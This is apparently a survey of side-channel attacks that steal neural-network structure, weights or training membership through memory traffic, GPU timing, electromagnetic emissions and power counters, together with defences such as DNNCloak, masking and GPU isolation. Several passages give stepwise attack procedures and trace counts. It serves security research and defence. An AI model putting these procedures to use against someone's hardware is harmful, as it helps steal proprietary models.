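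Only 256 filters of size 5 × 5 fit the observations. The attacker can also detect the pooling layer, because the grid produces 186,624 output values (27 × 27 × 256) but the chip sends only 43,264 to external memory.

In simulations, this method found only the correct structure for each of LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2. Weerasena and Mishra tested three grid sizes for each of the two designs. They confirmed the results for two weight-stationary grids on an FPGA, using Trojans they had built into the circuit to count the traffic.

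Narrowing the possibilities to one candidate is a clear improvement on the 24 that Hua and colleagues found for AlexNet, but it requires much deeper access. An attacker who can tap the wires that feed the multipliers could probably copy the weights as well, since the chip must decrypt them before using them. The method does not apply directly to networks with sparse layers, and it assumes that pooling layers use small windows, no padding and a stride greater than 1.

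### DeepSniffer and the order of layers on a GPU

A GPU's memory traffic is harder to interpret. Its caches handle some reads and writes before they reach memory, and its software may implement the same kind of layer in several ways. The software divides a network into kernels, which are functions that run on the GPU, and the number of kernels per layer varies. An attacker may therefore not know where one layer ends and the next begins.

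*DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) treated identifying a network's layers as a speech recognition problem. A speech recogniser uses both the sound of each word and the words around it. Similarly, DeepSniffer uses how long each kernel ran and how much it read and wrote, together with the usual order of layers. For instance, a ReLU often follows a convolution, but a fully connected layer seldom does. A classifier that ignored this order misidentified 30% of kernels on average, and more than half in deeper networks.

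The attacker needs physical access to the GPU but no prior knowledge of the network or its software. Hu and colleagues considered two levels of access. Electromagnetic (EM) measurements could give the amount of memory traffic and the running times, which are enough to recover the structure of a network that is a simple chain of layers. Probing the memory bus also gives the addresses, which reveal shortcuts and branches because each layer must read from where an earlier layer wrote its output.

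They trained the recogniser on 80% of a set of 8,500 randomly generated networks and tested it on families that included VGG, ResNet and NASNet. The GPU was an Nvidia K40, a card from 2013. They used its performance counters to imitate what a probe on the memory bus would record, rather than probing the bus itself. Measurements from a real probe would presumably be noisier.

DeepSniffer estimates layer sizes only roughly. Almost none of a ReLU layer's input is in the cache, so the amount of data the layer reads from memory is close to the full size of the previous layer's output. The attacker then picks any filter sizes that fit these estimates.

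Even this approximate copy was useful for attacking the original network. Hu and colleagues built an imitation, searched for altered images that it misclassified, and tried those images on the original. The success rate was 75.9%, compared with 14.6–25.5% for imitations built without knowledge of the structure.

### Contention between programs

Other attacks use a program instead of a probe. Leaky DNN, also from 2020, exploited the delays when a GPU switches between two programs. Mohammadi and colleagues describe it as recovering structural details, including layer dimensions, on a shared GPU. The victim was training its network, and training runs the same layers many times, which gives the attacker many chances to observe them. Mohammadi and colleagues also describe Spy in the GPU-box, which extended contention attacks to computers with several GPUs. The attacker's program competed for the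 cache of a different GPU and inferred information about the model running there.

In many phones and embedded devices, the CPU and GPU share memory. Cieslewicz (2022), in *Extracting Neural Network Models via Contention-Based Side Channel Attacks*, exploited this on Nvidia's Xavier AGX. The attacker's program runs on the CPU without special permissions and continuously copies data at around 52 GB per second. When the GPU uses more memory bandwidth, the copying slows down. Each type of layer uses memory differently, so the changes in copying speed form a recognisable pattern.

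Like DeepSniffer, the attack used methods from speech recognition to convert the pattern into a sequence of layers. It combined several recordings of the same network to reduce noise, and on average it got 5% of the layers wrong. It recovered the order of the layers but not their sizes.

Bandwidth can reveal a neural network's structure even if the chip encrypts its memory addresses. Che and Wang measured an average of 95 memory accesses per millisecond in convolutional layers and 32 in pooling layers. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) presents an attack that uses only bandwidth information. On a shared accelerator, the attacker can infer the victim's bandwidth from contention. Cloud software also records each customer's bandwidth to manage the service, so an attacker who obtained these records would not need to create contention.

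### Measuring another program's turn on the GPU

A more recent attack needs no contention for caches or memory. By default, programs sharing an Nvidia GPU are time-sliced, meaning that each gets the whole GPU for a short turn. Kim, Lim and colleagues, in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026), found that a turn has a maximum length and that a program gives up the rest of its turn if it finishes its work sooner.

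The attacker runs an empty loop that takes slightly longer than one turn. Suppose a turn lasts at most 2 milliseconds and the loop needs 3. The GPU runs the loop for 2 milliseconds, switches to the victim, then returns to finish the loop. If the attacker measures 4.2 milliseconds in total, the victim's turn lasted 1.2. Repeating the measurement shows how the victim uses the GPU over time. The attacker needs only ordinary timing functions from Nvidia's programming tools.

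Kim and colleagues recorded 20 image-recognition networks during training in PyTorch on three generations of Nvidia GPUs released between 2018 and 2022 (Turing, Ampere and Ada Lovelace). A classifier identified the network with an average F1 score of 94.4%, and changing the training images made little difference. The score was 85.9% with a fixed number of background programs running, and fell as low as 50.2% when that number varied.

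The classifier that Kim and colleagues use for what they call model recovery only identifies which of the 20 networks in its training set a victim is running. It does not determine the layers of an unfamiliar network.

Timing can also reveal inputs. *Telekine*, a 2020 paper on cloud GPUs, describes an attack that classified ImageNet images using only the timing of GPU kernels. The attack would work even if the GPU protected its data from the cloud operator, because the operator could still observe when kernels ran.

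Mixture-of-experts models could leak more than ordinary networks through memory traffic. GATEBLEED could distinguish experts by timing only when their sizes clearly differed. But each expert's weights are stored at different addresses, so an attacker who could see which addresses the GPU read should be able to identify which expert was used, even if all the experts were the same size.

### What GPU sharing modes separate

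Time-slicing prevents two programs from using the GPU's arithmetic units at once, but it exposes how long each program's turn lasts. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) instead lets several programs run side by side, which makes better use of the GPU. Kim and colleagues could still detect turns with MPS enabled. In a separate test, they identified which of 200 websites Chrome was displaying. Their accuracy was 92.1% under the default settings and 93.6% with MPS.

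Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) mode, available on many of its data-centre GPUs since the A100, separates programs more strictly. It divides the chip into instances that each have their own arithmetic units and their own share of the cache and memory bandwidth. Programs in different instances do not have to take turns, so MIG should prevent the time-slice attack between instances. The instances still share the card's power supply and its connection to the host computer. MIG also does not protect against someone who probes the memory bus.

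### Hiding memory accesses

Oblivious RAM would hide the addresses completely, but each access to a memory with a million addresses would require about 20 real ones. A network's speed already depends heavily on memory speed, so Liu and colleagues looked for a method with less overhead that protects only the transition from one layer to the next.

Shortly before each layer boundary, the accelerator moves a small group of values to new, secretly chosen addresses, in a fixed pattern that reveals nothing about where each value went. It also adds dummy accesses within the group, and the compiler scatters all the network's data across memory in advance. The attacker then can't tell exactly when the layer ended or how much data belonged to it.

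Liu and colleagues simulated this on four small networks with four to eight layers. Without protection, between one and eight structures fitted the traffic. With all the measures in place, the number rose by many orders of magnitude. The cost depended on how many addresses the accelerator moved at each boundary:

| Addresses moved, at most | Average extra memory accesses | Range across networks |
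|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.5% | 1.8–9.3% |
| 128 | 11.2% | 3.1–26.4% |
| 256 | 16.6% | 6.8–38.0% |
| 512 | 39.3% | 17.2–87.6% |

The overhead should be smaller for networks with larger layers, because the number of moved addresses stays the same. But the attacker's uncertainty about a layer's size also stays the same, so it is a smaller fraction of a larger layer. If the accelerator moves 512 addresses at each end of the AlexNet layer above, the attacker's count of 43,264 output values would be wrong by at most about 2%. An attacker who assumed that the number of filters was a multiple of 64 might still find the right size.

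Che and Wang object that moving data does not hide the basic pattern of writing a layer's output and then reading it back. They also say that tracking the moved data would need a table too large for the chip. The second objection seems weaker, because Liu and colleagues calculate the new addresses with a secret formula instead of looking them up.

DNNCloak, Che and Wang's own defence, creates false layer boundaries by splitting each layer into an average of 32 smaller ones, which all write and read data as if they were real layers. It also keeps part of each output on the chip, so that the visible traffic understates the layer's size, and adds dummy accesses to pooling layers to make them look like convolutions. For AlexNet, it raised the number of possible structures from 24 to about 1.28 × 10¹³.

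To protect the weights, DNNCloak shuffles the numbers in each filter and encrypts only the information needed to put them back in order. It also replaces the smallest weights with zeros and does not store them. Che and Wang simulated the time spent on memory accesses for four networks, relative to an unprotected accelerator:

| Protection | Memory time |
|---|---|
| Encrypting all weights, without hiding accesses | 1.59 |
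| DNNCloak, keeping all weights | 1.26 |
| DNNCloak, with 40% of weights set to zero | 0.86 |

The saving in the last figure comes from removing weights, which would also speed up an unprotected accelerator, so the 26% increase is a better estimate of the protection's overhead. Removing the weights reduced VGG-16's accuracy by less than 0.1%.

Both defences were designed for external memory. Weerasena and Mishra suggest protecting traffic inside a dataflow accelerator with dummy operations, decoy data paths, numbers of varying precision and a random storage order, but they did not test these measures. *Telekine* proposes a defence for cloud GPUs that makes the timing of kernels and messages independent of the secret data. The defence protects against an operator who watches the GPU's activity from outside, and relies on a GPU that can already keep the data itself private.

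## Weights recovered from electromagnetic emissions

Memory traffic exposes weights only on accelerators that skip zeros, and only as ratios. An electromagnetic (EM) probe can pick up emissions from the multiplications, so an attacker can use correlation power analysis (CPA) to test guesses at each weight. Researchers have recovered weights this way from microcontrollers and small GPUs. However, Qaiss and colleagues knew of no attack that had recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from such a device.

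### Microcontrollers

In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues attacked small fully connected networks on an 8-bit Atmel microcontroller and a 32-bit Arm Cortex-M3. These chips do one multiplication at a time, so a single EM trace showed each neuron as a row of multiplications followed by an activation function. They could count the neurons by eye, and they identified the activation function by its running time. On the Atmel chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds and softmax about 814. Sigmoid and tanh both averaged just under 190, but their times varied with the input in different ways.

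The traces did not clearly show where one layer ended and the next began. To find the boundary, the attacker runs CPA on a neuron twice, first assuming that it receives the same inputs as the neurons before it and then assuming that it receives their outputs. The assumption that gives the stronger correlation is the right one.

To recover the weights, Batina and colleagues used 1,000 traces and tested values from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.01. They recovered the sign separately. A version of the attack that tested only the leading binary digits recovered a weight of 0.89 as 0.890625. The attack needed about twice as many traces on the Cortex-M3. The largest network they show had only 16 neurons in its hidden layers.

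The attack also works in reverse, recovering a secret input to a known network. The first layer multiplies each input value by many weights, so one trace contains many readings that depend on the same unknown number. About 20 multiplications were enough to recover that number.

In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered a 32-bit floating-point weight exactly from power measurements of a Cortex-M4. They used a profiled attack, in which the attacker first practises on a device loaded with known weights. They recorded 50,000 practice traces from 500 random networks and grouped them by the Hamming weight of the first product. For each group, they calculated the average power at five moments and the noise around it. The attacker then works out which group each candidate weight would produce for each input, and picks the candidate whose groups best fit the new traces.

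Like the Cortex-M7 attack by Joud and colleagues, this one narrows the search in stages:

1. The attacker tests 40,001 values between −2 and 2, using only the leading bits of each product, and keeps the best six.
2. The attacker tests 201 closely spaced values around each of the six, using more bits, and keeps the best one overall.
3. The attacker tests 22,550 exact 32-bit values, using all the bits.

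The last stage includes values that are 2, 4 or more times larger or smaller than the best candidate. Halving a floating-point number changes only its exponent, so 1.43 and 0.715 give products with the same binary digits but different exponents. After the first stage, five of the six remaining candidates were values of this kind. Qaiss and colleagues found the same ambiguity in simulation and warned that noise would make it very hard to resolve.

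Fillo and colleagues recovered a weight in 99% of trials with only 171 traces, and in all trials with 263 or more. But they attacked only one weight, 1.43, which was the first one the program used. They also practised on the same board they attacked, and ran it at 7.37 MHz. The program did its floating-point arithmetic in software, which spreads each multiplication over many instructions and gives the attacker several chances to measure it.

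### Neighbours that share an input

On parallel hardware, each reading combines signals from many multiplications. Brosch and colleagues studied how quickly this defeats an attacker who measures the whole chip's power consumption. The multiply-accumulate (MAC) units in their design share an input but hold different weights.

Suppose three units hold the weights 5, 3 and 6, and the attacker wants to recover the 5. The table shows the Hamming weight of each unit's first product, using the same inputs as the CPA example in the first section:

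| Input | Weight 5 | Weight 3 | Weight 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| 11 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 13 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Correlation with total | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.81 | |

The attacker sees only the total, so a guess of 3 or 6 ranks above the correct guess of 5. Repeating the measurements would not help, because these readings contain no random noise. The other units interfere in a regular way because they all process the same input.

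In this example the best guesses are at least real weights from neighbouring units, but with more units they no longer are. In noise-free simulations, wrong guesses scored higher than the correct one from about ten units when the attacker targeted the first product, and from about 15 when the target was a later running total. Brosch and colleagues then built the design on an FPGA running at 1 MHz. About 20,000 traces were enough to recover weights from a single unit. From about eight units, none of the weights in use scored highest, even with 100,000 traces.

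Brosch and colleagues suggest that accelerators with more than 15 processing units need no further protection against an attacker who measures only the whole chip. An attacker would then need a small EM probe that picks up only a few units at a time. The threshold applies to designs in which the units share an input. If they process different inputs, their activity is closer to random noise, which an attacker can overcome by collecting more traces.

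### BarraCUDA

A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32 called warps, and the threads in a warp normally carry out the same instruction together. An EM probe picks up their combined activity. The start time of each warp also varies between runs, so the signal from a particular multiplication appears at different points in different traces.

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, nevertheless recovered weights from two of Nvidia's Jetson computers, which are small boards for robots, cameras and similar devices. Earlier physical attacks on GPUs had found only a model's structure. The researchers removed the heatsinks and held a probe between capacitors next to the chip. The attacker knows the model's structure and has an identical device for practice:

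1. The attacker examines the compiled code to learn the order in which the GPU adds up the products.
2. On the practice device, the attacker records one set of traces with a fixed weight and another with random values for that weight. The moments at which the two sets differ are those at which the weight leaks.
3. On the victim's device, the attacker records traces for known inputs and runs CPA on the running totals at those moments.

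The target was a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| General arithmetic units | 128 | 1,024 |
| Clock speed | 920 MHz | 625 MHz |
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked | First two | First |
| Weights and biases recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect traces | 10 days | 1 day |

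Recovering 8-bit weights took about 300,000 traces on average. Processing 16 images at once instead of one increased the number of threads from 512 to 7,232, but 500,000 traces were still enough. The GPU can run only a limited number of threads at once, and the rest have to wait.

On the Orin Nano, the instruction for 8-bit numbers multiplies four pairs at once and adds all four products to the running total. The total therefore depends on four unknown weights, which have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations. In the first layer, the attacker can set three of the four inputs to zero and test only 256 values for the remaining weight. In deeper layers, the attacker would have to find images that produce zeros in the right places, which Horvath and colleagues did not attempt.

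Even with good traces, analysis took about six minutes per 16-bit weight. At that rate, a million weights would take more than 11 years on one machine, although many machines could share the work. The network's weights were random numbers between −5 and 5 rather than trained values, which later turned out to matter.

### Kraken and the whole warp

BarraCUDA predicts the running total of one thread and treats all the others as noise. But many of those threads multiply the same weight by different inputs, so an attacker who knows the inputs can predict the activity of all these threads from one guess at the weight. This was impossible in the design that Brosch and colleagues studied, because the neighbouring units held other unknown weights.

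Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, used this idea to attack tensor cores, the GPU's dedicated units for matrix multiplication. The victim was a small two-layer network with 8-bit weights on a Jetson Orin Nano, this time running at 920 MHz. A single tensor-core instruction multiplies 16 rows of inputs by eight columns of weights, so it uses each weight in 16 different sums. The attacker predicts the total number of bits that flip when the GPU stores these sums:

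P = Σᵢ HD(old sumᵢ, new sumᵢ), for i = 1 to 16

HD is the Hamming distance. If the 16 sums vary independently and by similar amounts, predicting all of them gives a correlation four times as high as predicting one, because √16 = 4. The number of traces needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, so in this ideal case the attacker needs about a sixteenth as many.

The same weight also appears at different times in a trace, since a convolutional filter slides across the whole image. Kraken combines these moments too. It takes the readings at two moments, adds them and squares the result:

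t = (t₁ + t₂)²

It then correlates t with the sum of the two predictions. The method extends to three or more moments. It is adapted from attacks on masked encryption, which must combine readings to remove the masks. Here, combining readings only reduces the number of traces needed.

Horvath and colleagues recovered all 288 weights in the network's first layer. They give the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. They contrast this with the millions that BarraCUDA needed, but BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights was 300,000. The improvement is therefore smaller than it sounds, although they attacked tensor cores, which do more work at once than the units BarraCUDA attacked, and the clock was faster. Combining three moments helped more. In the example they show, the correct weight ranked first after just over 10,000 traces. The position of the probe still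 mattered most, and the attacker still had to set three of every four inputs to zero.

### Measurements from a metre away

The same researchers tested whether weights leak beyond the chip's immediate surroundings. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on an Nvidia RTX 4090 desktop graphics card with its heatsink in place. They pointed an antenna at the card and tuned a radio receiver to 2,565 MHz, the card's normal boost frequency. The signal clearly showed how many tokens the model generated.

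Recovering weights was much harder. The attack used 2 million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, recorded with the antenna 100 cm away behind glass. Each stored sum depended on eight weights, and the attacker was assumed to know seven of them already, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. In tests on one weight from each of three matrices in the model's first layer, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. At 25 cm without glass, half as many traces gave better results.

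A real attacker would not know the other seven weights. The attacker could hold their inputs constant and guess their combined contribution along with the eighth weight, but this would take up to 2⁴⁴ guesses per weight. This approach is also impractical with a language model, because the first layer receives embeddings from a fixed table instead of numbers the attacker can choose. Horvath and colleagues describe the attack as a proof of concept with limited practical use.

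They suggest that the most realistic target is a public model that a company has adapted by training a small set of additional weights, because the attacker would need to recover only those weights. Even so, the experiment is evidence that some information about weights can be detected a metre from the card, but not that anyone can extract a model from that distance.

### A simulated attacker with perfect measurements

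The Jetson attacks recovered only one or two layers, so they do not show whether an attacker with better equipment could recover every layer. Qaiss and colleagues tested this with their noise-free simulation, in which the attacker sees the exact number of bits that flip at every step. The attacker knows the model's structure and, as in the Cortex-M7 attack, recovers the weights in order.

Qaiss and colleagues mainly targeted an eight-layer network with about 550,000 weights that computed with 16-bit floating-point numbers. It was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They identified two main reasons why recovering the weights exactly was so much harder than recovering a cipher's key.

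**Rounding.** Neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 0.0078125 apart between 8 and 16, but only about 0.00049 apart between 0.5 and 1. Suppose the attacker has to choose between a weight of 0.5 and the next possible value, 0.50048828125:

| Running total before | Input | New total with 0.5 | New total with 0.50048828125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.250244140625 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| 8 | 0.5078125 | 8.25 | 8.2578125 |

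If the running total starts at zero, the two weights give different results. If it starts at 8, the exact sums are 8.25 and 8.250244140625, and the processor rounds both to 8.25. All 49 possible weights from 0.4921875 to 0.5078125 give the same stored total when it starts at 8, so no measurement of that total can separate them, however precise.

In the third row, a different input separates the two weights because one sum falls just past the point where rounding goes up. Only about one input in 32 separates them when the totals and inputs are this size. Even then, two different totals may flip the same number of bits, which hides the difference.

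Running totals tend to grow as the processor adds more products, so later weights in a sum are harder to distinguish from wrong candidates. For the first weight in a sum, the nearest wrong candidate gave the same stored value as the correct weight for about 25% of inputs. This share rose to about 50% for the second weight and approached 100% for the last weights in long sums.

Correlation power analysis needs values that change from one trace to the next. If the input to a weight is zero in 990 out of 1,000 traces, only the other ten contain information about that weight. Values in a cipher stay varied because ciphers are built to scramble data thoroughly. An image classifier gradually reduces many different images to a few categories, so its values tend to vary less in later layers.

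The choice of inputs and weights affects the attack more than earlier researchers had assumed. Random pixels gave more errors than real photographs in nearly every layer. Networks with random weights were also poor substitutes for trained ones. When Qaiss and colleagues drew the weights from −5 to 5, as in BarraCUDA, the outputs grew too large for the number format from the fourth layer onwards. With the usual starting values for training, the outputs shrank towards zero. In both cases, an attacker with 10,000 traces recovered nothing correctly from the fourth or fifth layer onwards.

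Convolutional layers are somewhat easier to attack because they apply each filter at many positions. For each weight, Qaiss and colleagues chose the position with the most varied inputs. This choice turned a failed attack on VGG-11 into one that produced a copy as accurate as the original.

### Trace counts with and without noise

The next table shows how many perfect traces the attacker needed. The figures for networks are for matching the original's accuracy, not for recovering exact weights:

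| Target | Layers | Weights | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, full key | – | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small CIFAR-10 network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

Depth appears to matter more than size, since VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights. Within VGG-11, the second layer needed about 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Qaiss and colleagues call this growth exponential. It cannot have continued at that rate through the whole network, because 20,000 traces were enough for a working copy of all 11 layers. Later layers may tolerate more errors.

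The signal from one 16-bit total is at most 16 flipped bits. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 4 bits to the small network's traces raised the number required from 5,000 to about 200,000. With a standard deviation of 8 bits, about 400,000 were required, and with 16 bits, even 800,000 were too few.

Real measurements are far noisier. To estimate the noise, Qaiss and colleagues reproduced BarraCUDA's conditions in their simulation and adjusted the noise until the results matched. The best fit was a standard deviation of 850 bits, more than 50 times the largest possible signal. At this noise level, they attacked a trained EfficientNet-B0 with 12.24 million traces and exactly recovered only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer and 1.7% in the second. Recovering the first layer alone would therefore take more than ten million traces.

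This estimate is based on the older attack, which predicts one thread at a time. Predicting 16 sums together, as Kraken does, would ideally reduce the effective noise to about 210 bits, and combining several moments would reduce it further. That would help with the first layer, but the noise would still be far above the 16 bits at which 800,000 traces were not enough to copy the small network.

Networks that use 8-bit integers may be easier targets. Their running totals are 32-bit integers, so adding a product involves no rounding. Kraken recovered a complete first layer from a network in this format. Qaiss and colleagues did not test integer networks. But the inputs to deep layers would presumably still become less varied, and converting results back to 8 bits between layers would discard some information.

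### Exact weights and working copies

A neural network can work well with many slightly wrong weights, whereas a recovered encryption key is useless if even one bit is wrong. In the simulations, 5,000 traces were enough to produce a copy of the eight-layer network that matched the original's accuracy of 84.45%, but 150,000 traces were not enough to recover all its weights exactly.

Rounding makes exact recovery difficult but also less necessary, because it can erase the effect of small errors in the weights. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the running totals were identical to the originals within a few steps. ReLU removes other errors because it turns every negative number into zero. Some weights always receive an input of zero, so the attacker cannot recover them but doesn't need to.

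A working copy can also help an attacker fool the original network, as DeepSniffer's imitations did. Images altered using the copy made from 5,000 traces fooled the original almost as often as images altered using an exact copy.

An incomplete copy still has some value, because the attacker can keep the layers recovered before the attack starts to fail and train the rest. The attacker can tell where that happens because the best guess no longer stands out from the others. The more layers Qaiss and colleagues had recovered, the less training data they needed to match the original. ResNet-18 is therefore less safe than the failure at 200,000 traces suggests. However, analysing those traces took about 2,400 GPU hours, which would cost more than $5,000 at cloud prices. Training a network of this size on CIFAR-10 costs far less, so the theft would make sense only if the attacker could not obtain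 suitable training data.

In the Computer Architecture Today post, Rakin argues that an attacker often may not need the weights' exact values. The attacker could train a copy that behaves like the original with the help of coarser information, such as which weights are zero, their signs, their general distribution or the number of bits used to store them. THOR's map of zero weights is one example.

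The idea is plausible, but Rakin gives no measurements of how much coarse information helps and leaves that question to future research. The results from Qaiss and colleagues support a narrower claim, because their partial copies contained accurate weights from the early layers. Both approaches also require some training data, which Rakin acknowledges an attacker may not have, even on a shared cloud machine.

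### Shielding and masking

Metal shielding should stop the attack from a metre away, but it does little against someone who owns the device and can remove the shielding. Masking would also protect against a nearby probe, because the attacker could no longer predict the values the chip processes. However, it requires a steady supply of random numbers and considerably more computation, which is a serious drawback for a chip designed to multiply quickly.

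In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues suggest a measure with less overhead, which is to start each running total from the bias so that the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together. With 16-bit numbers, this raises the number of combinations from at most 65,536 to about 4.3 billion. The amount of arithmetic stays the same. The change does not suit the 8-bit programs they attacked, which store the bias in a different format from the running total.

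Nvidia acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and advised users to follow its guidelines for preventing physical access. A company that sells cameras or robots to the public cannot easily follow that advice.

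## Workloads identified from power readings

Recovering weights from a chip's emissions can take millions of traces. Finding out what layers a network has, or whether a chip is training a network, takes far fewer, because layers and training affect power consumption for milliseconds or seconds at a time. Readings this coarse do not always require a probe, since many processors measure their own energy use and let software read the result.

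### Energy counters

Intel's energy counters are part of Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), a feature that lets software monitor and cap power consumption. Each counter covers one part of the machine, such as the processor's cores or the main memory, and holds the total energy that part has used. The unit is usually the microjoule, according to *Harvesting energy consumption on European HPC systems* (2025). A program calculates average power by reading the counter twice and dividing the increase by the time between readings. If the total rises by 20,000 microjoules in a millisecond, the average power was 20 watts. AMD processors have similar counters, including one for each core.

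Nvidia's GPUs also report their energy and power to software, but more coarsely. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains that each power reading is an average over one second, so it can't show brief stages of inference.

Attacks that use energy counters measure power consumption, as physical attacks do, but they run from a program on the same machine, without physical access to the hardware, as cache attacks do. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, call such attacks software-based. They list one that identified image-recognition networks using Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, without special privileges. Another used RAPL to find out which ReLUs were active in a network inside an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area of memory, and then worked out the network's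 weights. Most attacks of this kind recover only a model's structure.

### Layers from a thousand readings a second

*DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) recovered model structure from RAPL readings on a computer with an Intel Xeon W-2123 processor. The attacker and victim ran in separate Docker containers, which share an operating system but keep their files separate. The attacker sent the network a query and read the counters for the cores and main memory 1,000 times per second. An earlier attack with a magnetic probe on a GPU had used at least 47,000 readings per second.

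At this sampling rate, the boundaries between layers are hard to see. Gao and colleagues trained a neural network to label every reading with the type of layer running at that moment. It combines a network that recognises shapes in the trace with one that learns the usual order of layers. Other networks then estimate each layer's settings from its part of the trace.

The number of filters has too many possible values to recognise directly, so the attacker first estimates the amount of computation. In a convolutional layer, each filter needs one MAC per weight at every output position of every image in the query. The example layer from *Cache Telepathy* has 1,152 weights per filter and 784 output positions, so with 128 images each filter needs about 116 million MACs. If the attacker estimates a total of 28 billion MACs, dividing by 116 million gives about 242 filters, which rounds to 256,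 the nearest power of two.

Rounding makes the method tolerant of errors, since any estimate from about 182 to 362 filters gives 256. But it also makes the attack always get some layers wrong, such as AlexNet's first layer, which has 96 filters that the attacker would round to 128.

Gao and colleagues generated 11,152 networks with between 2 and 152 layers, including variants of VGG and ResNet. They trained the attack on 10,000 of them and tested it on the rest, using one recording for each combination of network and image size. The recovered layer sequences were 99.75% similar to the true ones on average, and the F1 score for layer settings was 99.60%.

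The accuracy depended on the conditions:

| Test conditions | Similarity of layer sequence |
|---|---|
| Same computer for practice and attack | 99.75% |
| Same, with only 500 practice networks | 96.23% |
| Web server running on the same computer | 94.77% |
| Heavy memory load on the same computer | 46.71% |
| Different Intel processor, no practice on it | 59.83% |
| Different Intel processor, after practice with 100 networks | 97.55% |

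The web server caused a smaller drop than the table suggests, because similarity for the 100 networks in that test was 98.13% without it.

Large queries also helped the attacker. Each contained 64 to 256 images, so an average layer ran for about a second and produced about 1,000 readings. With a single image, an average layer would produce only about 4 to 16 readings, and short layers might produce none. The attack would be much harder against a service that processes one image at a time.

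### What restricting the counters changed

Linux originally let any program read the RAPL counters. After researchers showed that the readings could help break encryption, Intel made them less precise, and Linux 5.10 restricted them to administrators. However, GitHub Advisory Database's */sys/devices/virtual/powercap accessible by default to containers* (2023) explains that the restriction did not protect many systems that use containers. An administrator inside a container usually has the same privileges as one outside it, so the operating system still allowed the reads, and DeepTheft used this gap.

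Gao and colleagues reported the problem to Docker in July 2023. By the end of October, Docker had released versions that hide the counters from containers by default. This blocks the attack as the researchers tested it, but leaves two other routes open.

The first is through virtual machines. Gao and colleagues could read the counters on six of the 12 types of Amazon virtual machine they tried. On one of them, a network's energy trace was similar in shape to the trace from their own computer. They did not carry out the attack between two virtual machines. All six types were large, which presumably leaves less room for another customer on the same hardware.

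The second route is the processor's clock speed, which the processor adjusts partly according to the power it is using. Ordinary programs could read the speed even where Linux had restricted the energy counters. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 speed readings per second, and similarity was still 99.04%. Turning off the automatic speed changes would prevent this version of the attack but would probably reduce performance.

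### Layer counts and filter sizes from NVDLA

An attacker with a probe can read similar facts from a dedicated accelerator. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay measured the power consumption of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator design, which it uses in its Jetson Xavier computers. They loaded the smallest version onto an FPGA with a simple processor running Linux.

NVDLA ran at 50 MHz, and inference with a four-layer network took about half a second. The researchers sampled the power two billion times per second, too fast for their oscilloscope to store a whole run, so they repeated the same inference and recorded a different part each time. Electronic filters removed much of the noise from Linux and from other parts of the chip.

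Each layer appeared as a large peak, so the researchers could count the layers. Within a layer, the trace revealed further details:

- **Layer type.** Convolutional and fully connected layers use many multipliers and consume much more power than pooling layers. Convolutions produce evenly spaced peaks, while the peaks of a fully connected layer run together.
- **Filter size.** A larger filter needs more steps, so each peak is wider and the layer takes longer.
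- **Number of filters.** This version of NVDLA processes up to eight filters at once. A layer with 20 filters therefore runs in three batches, of eight, eight and four. Three batches mean 17 to 24 filters, and the power used by the last batch narrows this to the exact number.
- **Border and stride.** A wider border adds peaks, and a larger stride removes them.

Brosch and colleagues found that parallel multipliers make individual weights harder to recover, but here the multipliers' combined power consumption reveals how many filters are running.

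Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to read four of these settings automatically. On 100 traces from LeNet, a small network that recognises digits, the classifiers identified the filter size and the number of parallel filters every time, the size of the pooling window 99% of the time, and the type of pooling (average or maximum) 95% of the time.

These tests covered only LeNet's first convolutional and pooling layers, and the researchers considered only filters 3, 5 or 7 points wide. They expected the method to work on larger networks such as AlexNet but did not test this, and they did not try to recover weights or inputs. Larger versions of NVDLA can do more work in parallel, which might make the individual steps harder to see.

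### Training data and power consumption

Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, used power traces to infer whether an image was in a network's training data. Their attack works on ordinary networks that always run every layer, and the attacker doesn't need to see the network's output. GATEBLEED, which inferred membership by timing Intel's matrix unit, needed a model that could skip layers.

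The attacker needs the device, an identical one for practice, the network's structure, images similar to the training data, and the correct label of the image in question. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains four imitation networks on the similar images, leaving some images out of the training.
2. The attacker runs these networks on the practice device and records the power for images they were and were not trained on.
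3. The attacker finds the part of the trace where the two groups differ most and trains a classifier on it.
4. The attacker runs the image in question on the victim's device, averages five recordings, and gives the result to the classifier.

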